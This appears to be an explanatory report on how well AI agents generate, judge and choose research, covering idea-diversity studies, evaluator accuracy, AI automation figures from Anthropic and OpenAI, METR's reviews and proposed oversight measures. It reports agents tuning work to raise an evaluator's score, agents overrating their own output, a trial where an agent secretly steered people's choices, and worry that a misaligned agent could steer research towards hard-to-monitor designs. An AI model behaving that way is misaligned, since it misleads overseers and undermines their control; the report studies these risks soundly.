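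The model had many more attempts than the experts did. It generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 (5%) were distinct. Software removed the near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Two hundred ideas is still more than most researchers would write down on one topic, so the method still has some use despite the duplicates. But new ideas became rarer as the model generated more, so another 4,000 would have added few distinct ones.

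In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from either people or the model. Each expert spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average change in score, on a ten-point scale, from the review of the idea to the review of the finished project.

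| Criterion | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the experts', scoring them 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments, the experts' ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas and weaker evidence that the experts' ideas were better. It also casts doubt on any system that picks projects by how promising they sound.

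Both studies used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current models may well have better ideas. The shadow evaluations give some support for this, since the researchers in them found a 2026 model's first hypotheses reasonable. No published study appears to have repeated the 100-hour test with ideas from a current model.

Recent studies still find repetition, however. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared large sets of generated ideas with the ideas in published papers. Across several model families and fields, the models' ideas covered a much narrower range of types. In the pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), researchers asked Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to propose one research direction for each of 24 scientists. It proposed similar ideas for different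 scientists. Yet the directions suited their intended scientists better than they suited the others, so assigning ideas at random would add variety only by making them less useful.

Better prompts can help somewhat. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that separate sessions with a model gave less varied product ideas than separate people did, and that prompts aimed at the causes increased the variety. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still proposed similar things, mostly involving digital technology. Both studies concern general creative tasks, so they are indirect evidence about research, but they fit Bisht and colleagues' finding that ten models together produced few more distinct hypotheses than one.

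### Sampling and investigating

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, offer an explanation for this sameness. A language model's weights stay fixed while an agent works, so generating more ideas means drawing again from what the model already contains. Tree search, including the kind The AI Scientist uses, changes how the agent draws. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically", meaning by chance. They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

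- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions from what it observes during the work.
- It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
- It retains the improvement after the text leaves its context window.

For open-ended curiosity, they add a fifth condition, that the agent chooses for itself what to investigate.

A language model can improve its predictions without any change to its weights by reading the results of its earlier experiments. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy their first two conditions, but they reply that the agent still doesn't choose its next experiment for what it would learn, and that the improvement is lost when the context is cleared. This is a fair reply for an agent that only tries to raise a score, but notes can preserve findings, and a scaffold could require the agent to compare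 experiments by how much it expects to learn from each. Amayuelas and colleagues allow for such designs. Their conditions closely follow the tradition started by Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper, so an agent could fail them and still make useful discoveries, as AlphaEvolve has.

The conditions suggest experiments that would work on any agent. Testers could offer the agent two actions that are equally valuable for the task but not equally informative, and see which it prefers. They could also clear the agent's context but leave its notes, and check whether its predictions stay accurate.

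A few systems already choose actions for the information they are likely to yield. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about a simulated environment and revises them as it acts. It did best when its reward was prediction error, the older definition of curiosity, and worse when its reward was learning progress, which was hard to estimate. So prediction error can still be the better reward in practice, at least where noise isn't the main problem.

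AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting the fifth condition, according to Amayuelas and colleagues. It receives a dataset but no research goal. The system uses a language model to estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true, tests the hypothesis on the data, and then uses the model to estimate again. The size of the change, measured as Bayesian surprise, determines which hypotheses the system explores next. AutoDiscovery thus chooses its own questions, but people selected the data and wrote the standard for choosing, which rewards surprise regardless of how important the subject is.

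## Experiments on how well agents judge their own work

AutoDiscovery and similar systems can produce far more hypotheses than anyone could test, so an agent that sets its own agenda has to choose which ones to test and then evaluate the results. Suppose the laboratory's agent reports that a few practice sums restored a small model's ability to do arithmetic, and concludes that fine-tuning had only hidden the skill. The agent must judge whether this conclusion is correct and new, and whether it was worth pursuing.

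| Judgement | What a program can check | What experts can check | What only later use can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | whether the numbers match the logs, or a formal proof holds | whether the experiment supports the conclusion | whether the result holds for other models and laboratories |
| New | whether a database contains a similar text | whether an older result in other words says the same thing | usually nothing more |
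| Worth pursuing | very little | whether the question matters to the field today | whether later work builds on the answer |

A result can be correct and new but trivial. A failed project can still have been worth pursuing if it saves others from a serious mistake. Choosing a research direction depends mostly on judging what is worth pursuing, which a program is less able to check than correctness or novelty.

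### What weak judgement costs

Suppose the agent generates 100 ideas whose true quality Q follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It gives each idea a score S on the same scale, and the scores correlate r with true quality. An idea with score s then has an expected quality of r·s. The highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 on average, so the expected quality of the top-scored idea is:

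r · E[max S] ≈ 2.5r

The same r determines how often the agent would pick the better of two random ideas, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π of the time.

| Correlation r | Picks the better of two | Quality of the best-scored of 100 | Quality of the best-scored of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At r = 0.3, increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 raises the expected quality only from 0.75 to 0.97. The agent would need tens of billions of ideas to match an agent with r = 0.8 that has 100.

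The example overstates how well the weak judge would do, because it treats every idea as independent, whereas language models repeat themselves. Zhong and colleagues made some of their groups of agents up to 17 times larger, but the proposals' agreement with later human research plateaued well below the human level.

### Sound plans and correct results

An agent can save the most work by rejecting a flawed experiment before running it. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, leaving out the results, and asked twelve models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They then compared the models' answers with the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores.

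With ordinary instructions, the models approved on average 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the unsound ones. If an agent ran every proposal it approved at those rates, about 63% of its experiments would be sound, only slightly more than the 58% it would get by running all the proposals.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong. The models now approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 handled the strict instructions best, rejecting 72% of the unsound proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones. For most models, the instructions changed how readily they approved proposals more than how well they distinguished sound proposals from unsound ones.

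The conference reviewers had seen the results, so their scores could be an unfair standard for models that saw only the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers called unsound.

The AI Scientist also judges finished papers. Its automated reviewer writes five reviews under NeurIPS conference guidelines, each with scores, strengths and weaknesses. The model then acts as area chair, weighing the reviews and accepting or rejecting the paper. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR. They took their data on human reviewers from the 2021 run of NeurIPS's two-committee experiment.

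| | Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones. The 2025 papers came out after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the decisions. The model scored 69% on older papers, so memorisation probably helped only a little.

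Yamada and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs on par with people. The averages match, although they come from different conferences. However, the automated reviewer accepts many weak papers, whereas people reject many good ones. Accepting weak papers is the worse fault in an agent that screens its own output. If 5 of the agent's 100 drafts were good enough to publish, a reviewer with the automated reviewer's error rates would pass about 4 of them, along with 49 that were not.

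The reviewer's accuracy also depends heavily on the model it uses. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that an early version using GPT-4o was 70% accurate on 500 ICLR 2022 papers. *GUIDE* (2025) tested the same reviewing procedure with three other models on ICLR 2025 papers and measured accuracies from 41% to 61%. In Yamada and colleagues' sample from that year, a program that rejected every paper would have scored 56%.

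These tests used papers written by people, and AI reviewers may be less reliable on papers written by other AI systems. In *MLReplicate* (2026), three AI reviewers assessed 37 papers written by research systems. Human experts who then evaluated the systems' work were much more critical.

### An AI judge on freelance work

The Remote Labor Index allows a more direct comparison of human and AI judges, though on freelance projects such as architecture and animation rather than research. Human evaluators decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace those evaluators with an AI agent that opens both the agent's work and the professional's and inspects them as a client would. The developers adjusted the AI judge's threshold until it passed about 3% of the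 work by four earlier models, the same share that people had passed. They then had it judge the work of two newer models.

| Model | Share of projects people accepted | Share the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's figures were two to three times too high, but it still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order.

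The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the difficulty of inspecting the work. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom along with an attractive picture made by an image generator. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D file in professional software, which agents still do badly. ResearchArena's checks of papers against their code and logs showed that reviewers who read only the manuscript have a similar problem.

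An agent that only has to choose the better of two projects could use a judge that overrates both. But to decide whether a result is good enough to publish, or whether to stop working, it needs to know how good the work is. The correlation of 0.90 is for models' averages over many projects, so the same judge might rank two individual projects in the wrong order.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents tended to overrate their own output. It got better results by adding a separate critic and having the agent revise until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. But criticism helps only if it leads to the right changes, and the agents in the shadow evaluations made little use of their referee's objections.

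### Novelty and worth

Software can find papers similar to an idea, but someone still has to decide whether its differences from them matter. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested this judgement on research questions alone, without methods or results. They used language models to reconstruct the questions that each of 746 computer-science papers had addressed. Other models then read the background literature and proposed five questions of their own. AI judges scored these proposed questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

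The AI judges rated the generated questions as highly novel and often preferred them to the human authors' questions. This preference was stronger when the judges saw the questions side by side. Human experts preferred the authors' questions and found many of the generated ones too narrow, for example because they stayed close to a single background paper or dataset.

The scoring gave the generated questions an advantage, since the best of five competed against one. The authors' questions also had an advantage, because they came from well-cited papers. Neither advantage explains why the experts and the AI judges disagreed about the same questions. They may have disagreed partly because nobody had asked the AI judges about narrowness. When Sinhahajari and colleagues did ask, the AI scores came closer to the experts' view of which questions were obvious. An evaluator may therefore be able to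 recognise a fault that it would not look for on its own.

Judgements of worth are harder to test because experts disagree about them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% among the judgements they held with strong confidence.

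Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree on these pairs 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance.

If the pairs were random and quality followed a normal distribution, a score of 60% would correspond to r ≈ 0.31 and 77% to r ≈ 0.75, close to the two cases in the selection example. This comparison is rough because each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and pairs with a wide gap should be easier to judge than random ones. The test measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

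### Anthropic's next-step study

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of judgement in the middle of real investigations. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The test had three steps:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher took a detour, pursuing a direction that led the session off course before it recovered.
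2. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next.
3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

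Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which its researchers had chosen badly, so this result does not mean that Mythos Preview chooses better than they do. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report what proportion of all moments were detours, but if it were a quarter, a model that succeeded at 64% of detours and 20% of other moments would beat the researcher 31% of the time overall.

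The second set of moments tested the judge for bias and showed that it does not always favour AI suggestions. But the judge had information about the outcome of the researcher's choice and had to estimate the outcome of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. This hindsight worked against the researcher in the first set and in the researcher's favour in the second.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the measure compares models on the same kind of decision. But the rise amounts to about 17 more moments out of 129, and each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. Newer models may also phrase their suggestions in ways that a Claude judge prefers.

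Anthropic argues that the measure is relevant to whether a model could run an investigation by itself, because everyday research is largely a chain of next-step decisions. This is reasonable, but every session in the study already had a purpose. A step was better if it helped to explain the crash, and the session record soon showed whether the researcher's choice had helped. The study therefore tested only the choice of subgoals, not the judgment of whether the crash was worth explaining.

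Some of this skill could carry over to setting a research agenda, which requires dropping projects as well as starting them. An agent that recognises a dead end within a session might also recognise one within a project. But a model could get better at choosing each next step without getting better at comparing projects with different purposes. Anthropic lists choosing which problems matter among the areas where people still have an advantage.

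### How a score parts from good research

An agent that picks its highest-scoring idea will usually overrate it, even if its scores are unbiased across all its ideas. If scores correlate with true quality at r = 0.3, the top score among 100 ideas will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but that idea's expected quality will be only 0.75 above. The difference of 1.75 is error, since an idea can score highest because it is good or because the agent misjudged it. With 1,000 ideas, the top score is about 3.2 and the expected quality 0.97, so the gap grows to about 2.3, and the agent should trust its top score less.

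The gap can grow further if the agent revises its work to suit the evaluator, because the correlation r applies to ideas that nobody has adjusted to raise their scores. If better wording raises a score as much as a better experiment and takes less work, an agent that works only for the score will improve the wording. The score then becomes a worse guide to quality, as Goodhart's law predicts: a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

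Research agents come closest to matching people in presentation. In Zhong and colleagues' blinded review, AI proposals scored 4 points lower than human papers for presentation on a 100-point scale, but 20 points lower for expected success. An evaluator that gave too much weight to presentation would therefore miss much of the difference between the two.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to an AI reviewer, which also scores the new versions. If the reviewer consistently rewarded the wrong changes, a more capable agent would not make this loop reliable, so the developers first compared the reviewer with conference reviews of 650 papers. This check is sensible, but none of those papers had been revised to raise that reviewer's scores. The omission matters, since ScientistTwo's second round of revisions raised its own reviewer's score but not an outside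 reviewer's acceptance rate.

The held-back evaluator E_test protects against this on a bounded problem, and expert reviewers can do the same for a finished paper. A held-back test of a research question's worth is much harder to supply, because much of the evidence does not exist when the agent has to choose the question.

### Training research taste

Better judgement would make generated ideas more useful, and several groups tried to train it in 2026. Citations are the largest source of feedback. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a judge model trained on 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had far more citations. The model read the titles and abstracts, predicted which paper had more citations, and was rewarded when it was right.

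Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. The model reached 83.1% on papers published after the training period and 88.5% at predicting which of two ICLR papers had higher review scores. It also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member, so it had not simply learned that famous researchers attract citations.

The researchers then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model to propose ideas. Three other AI models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. Nobody ran experiments to test the ideas, and Si and colleagues' study of 43 expert-run projects shows that a promising idea can look much weaker after someone tests it.

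Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also trained an idea generator on predicted citations, taking the research goal into account. They compared its ideas with historical ideas for the same goal and found that estimated impact was higher after training than before. Including historical ideas makes the comparison better, but the impact is still an estimate.

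These results are good evidence that a model can learn what a research community tends to reward, but weaker evidence that it can learn which projects are worth doing. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main citation test without the special training, almost as high as the trained judge. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company, scored close to chance on the safety proposals in *TASTE*. The tests differ in many ways, but predicting citations well evidently doesn't guarantee judging proposals well.

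Citations also arrive years after the decision they would help with. Training on old papers avoids this delay as long as researchers in the field keep valuing the same things, but a new field has no old papers. Ideas that researchers dropped have no citations, so training on citations can't teach a judge which of them would have succeeded. And because the two papers in each pair came from the same field, the training never compared, say, a language-model project with a battery project.

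Feedback from an agent's own agenda would be more relevant but very scarce. A laboratory that finished 20 projects a year could form at most 190 pairs from them, and might wait years to learn which project in each pair had mattered more. Experts can judge the pairs sooner, but *TASTE* shows that it takes a lot of work to get even 92 pairs on which they mostly agree.

Experiments give faster feedback. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to predict which of two ideas for the same goal would perform better, before either was tested. An agent could collect such outcomes from its own work within days. The training addresses the trouble with concrete approaches that Zhong and colleagues found. It teaches a model which method is likely to work for a given goal, but not how to choose the goal.

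## Measurements, ratings and forecasts from AI developers and outside experts

AI companies must judge every day which research is worth doing, and they can use models that nobody outside them has tried. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Agents do far more of the work than they did at the start of the year, but the figures provide much less information about who chooses what the agents work on.

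### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index, which the company calls a prototype, measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and placed the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% by August. Leading meant completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so roughly two-thirds was collaboration under close human direction. Nothing that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint describes an AL5 system as one that would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. If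 Anthropic uses that definition, the top level of its index includes choosing the problem, a point that Epoch AI's own wording leaves open.

A percentage of "work" depends on how the work is counted. Suppose the laboratory with the forgetful language model does 100 jobs in a month. Ninety are routine, such as restarting a crashed run, and take half an hour each. The other ten are decisions about what to study next, and take eight hours each. If an agent leads 26 of the routine jobs, it leads 26% of the jobs but only 13 of the 125 hours, or about 10%. It leads none of the decisions that determine what the routine jobs are for. Agents also do things that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as repeating an experiment a fifth time, and these jobs raise their share without replacing human work.

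Work records can also understate the human share of the work. Software logs everything an agent does, but two researchers may decide over lunch to drop a project and write nothing down.

The self-rating mainly makes the exact figures less reliable. Suppose the autonomy of Anthropic's tasks follows a normal distribution, and the rater is too generous by 0.3 of a standard deviation. The true share of AI-led work would then be about 0.4% in February instead of 1%, and about 17% in August instead of 26%. The share would still have risen, so a steady bias of this size could not have produced the rise. A growing bias could explain part of it, for example if newer models describe their work more confidently in the records the rater reads.

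Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. People could check the ratings by redoing a sample of them by hand. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which would put them in a good position to do these checks.

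### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

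The definition doesn't include a success rate, so "can carry out" might mean most of the time or one time in ten. OpenAI's most relevant evidence concerns shorter tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed at 35% of tasks of that length. Together, these figures suggest that agents finish fewer than 18% of such tasks without any intervention. This calculation is rough because the figures may cover different periods and an AI classifier judged which sessions had succeeded. Researchers may also have intervened because they changed their minds, not because the agent needed help. A human intern would need help too, so the calculation doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but it does show that the agents work with a good deal of supervision.

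OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices, and the research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. By November the ratio had reached 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The number of experiments per researcher also rose, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown as well.

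OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. That category, technical help and the monitoring of training runs all grew through August. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

That fits OpenAI's account of people setting the priorities, but the company measured the shares in tokens, and decisions take very few tokens. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of code to test whether a small model could still do arithmetic after fine-tuning. A researcher might have asked for that test because of one sentence in the agent's previous report. By this measure, the agent would have contributed almost nothing to planning, even though its sentence set the direction of the work.

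OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes a system that would still work under human supervision as it advances deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Ratings by the people who use the agents

People who work with agents every day can rate separately the kinds of work that a single percentage combines. Nine core contributors to the language model *ZGCM-1* rated how independently agents had worked on each part of its development. They gave higher ratings to experimentation, monitoring and deployment than to the design of the architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that its agents succeed most often at monitoring runs. It is also what one would expect, because a monitoring agent soon learns whether a run has crashed,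 while an engineer may need a long training run to find out whether an architecture works well.

Nine people on one project are a small sample, and they were rating a way of working they had set up themselves. Their ranking of the tasks is more believable than the exact levels, because someone who overrates agents in general may still know where agents need the most help. The ratings also start too late to cover the choice of an agenda, because the team had already decided to build a compact model that would make up for its limited knowledge by reasoning at length and using tools.

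In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher ("L4" in Anthropic's grading) within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

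METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at 1%, though a company would want to act very differently in the two cases. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

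Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that the company counted a missing response as a negative one. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had read only summaries of them. Contacting only the people with alarming answers can bias a survey even without pressure, because nobody checks whether the others underestimated the model.

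The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". After running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR also doubted that employees can accurately estimate AI's effect on their work.

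METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. One of METR's objections was that AI progress could still speed up massively if agents did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people kept control of the overall direction. A company could therefore reach a dangerous pace of progress even if no agent chose a research question.

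### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

METR later looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic, working with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to interviews and to data on training, computing and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

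METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 without AI. AI would therefore make it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls. They said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. By Amdahl's law, the 12-fold estimate would be compatible with the lower one if 44% of the work that determines the company's pace had become 12 times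 faster and the rest had not changed.

Researchers disagree widely about how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through productivity gains would take roughly ten times the gain it observed at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if people did their work about five times faster, and that a 40-fold gain would do far more than double it. The October polls don't settle the disagreement because nobody knows how much the employees exaggerated.

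METR's estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR considered most useful, and Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway through the project. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

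METR found that AI contributes to research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, though it saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If METR's estimate is right, the pace of research roughly doubled while people were still directing the work. This supports the objection METR had raised in its review, and it means the faster pace is not evidence that agents have learned to choose research directions.

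### Measuring who sets the direction

The existing figures mostly measure how much agents do. Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures that focus on setting the direction of research, and they want companies to report these to governments or publish them.

The first is the automation level of each category of task, with a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task. An overall percentage can hide such a case. Suppose a company has four lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads ten of the forty tasks, or 25%. Those ten tasks could be spread across the four lines, two or three in each, with people taking part in every line. They could also make up one entire line, which people would only supervise from its first plan to its final analysis.

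The second measure is what agents may use without asking anyone, including training runs, evaluation software and computing power for experiments. Pistillo and colleagues would count both single agents and groups that can coordinate, since ten small budgets may add up to a large one.

Using both measures separates what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. An agent that works well alone but has to request every hour of computing time can't pursue its own research direction for long. An incompetent agent with a large budget can waste it but is unlikely to make much progress. Pistillo and colleagues are most worried about agents that have both skill and resources, because a misaligned one could steer a company's research towards designs that are hard to monitor.

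However, neither measure records who chose the research question. If a person told an agent to study why small models forget arithmetic, gave it a month of computing time and left it to lead every task, the agent would score highly on both measures without having chosen its subject. Companies could also record who proposed each project, which alternatives they considered and who could have refused it.

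Even that record would miss some of an agent's influence. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway. But the concern is reasonable, because a busy researcher who receives three well-argued proposals from an agent may approve one without thinking of a fourth. People could therefore approve every item on a research agenda that agents had largely set.

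Pistillo and colleagues suggest detecting such rubber-stamping by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones people reject. They intend this for decisions with severe or irreversible effects, such as approving an expensive training run. It would also work for choosing projects, where the laboratory could include a proposal whose question has no interesting answer and see whether anybody objects.

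Current safety monitoring is designed to detect harmful behaviour, not poor choices of project. Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. An agent that spent a month on a worthless question but did nothing harmful would probably not be flagged.

Companies don't yet report figures that outsiders could compare. Anthropic has published automation levels only as totals for all its research, while OpenAI has published success rates for each category of task but no automation levels. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring reports similar to Anthropic's.

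### Forecasts and the events they describe

People disagree about whether some milestones have already been reached, which makes later ones harder to forecast. Anthropic's framework for managing dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a stock-market filing on 2 November 2026, the company said it might soon reach this threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Her comment appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better versions of themselves.

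Forecasts for full automation describe quite different events. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave his odds in May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and also asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

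| Source | Event | Conditions | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | an automated AI researcher | works under human supervision; a company target | March 2028 |
| Clark | an AI system builds its successor | no human involvement | about 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | assumes that this happens before 2100 | median year 2050 |
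| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | the same | the same | median year 2047 |

Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect to reach complete handoff, with no people involved, between 2027 and 2028. They cite Clark's newsletter and OpenAI's September post. The OpenAI post doesn't support this, because the automated researcher OpenAI plans to build by March 2028 would work under supervision.

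Clark's odds are for a system that works without people, and they rise steeply. If 2027 ended without such a system, his figures would imply about a 43% chance of one in 2028 alone. The system would have to choose its own experiments, and probably its own questions about how to train a model, but it would not have to set a complete research agenda. People would already have decided that it should build a better model, and benchmarks would help it judge whether it had. In the laboratory's terms, the agent would choose questions within a field, but people would have chosen the field and set much of the standard for what is worthwhile.

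The Forecasting Research Institute's event is far more demanding, since it covers law, accountancy and every other desk job. The experts' median chance that it would happen before 2100 was 80%. Combined with their median year, this gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, if we treat the two medians as one person's forecast. Clark and the panel could both be right, because a company might automate its own research decades before AI surpassed nearly all professionals. Their forecasts would be much harder to reconcile if automated research quickly led to AI that was good at everything else, and a large part of the disagreement about dates is about whether it would.

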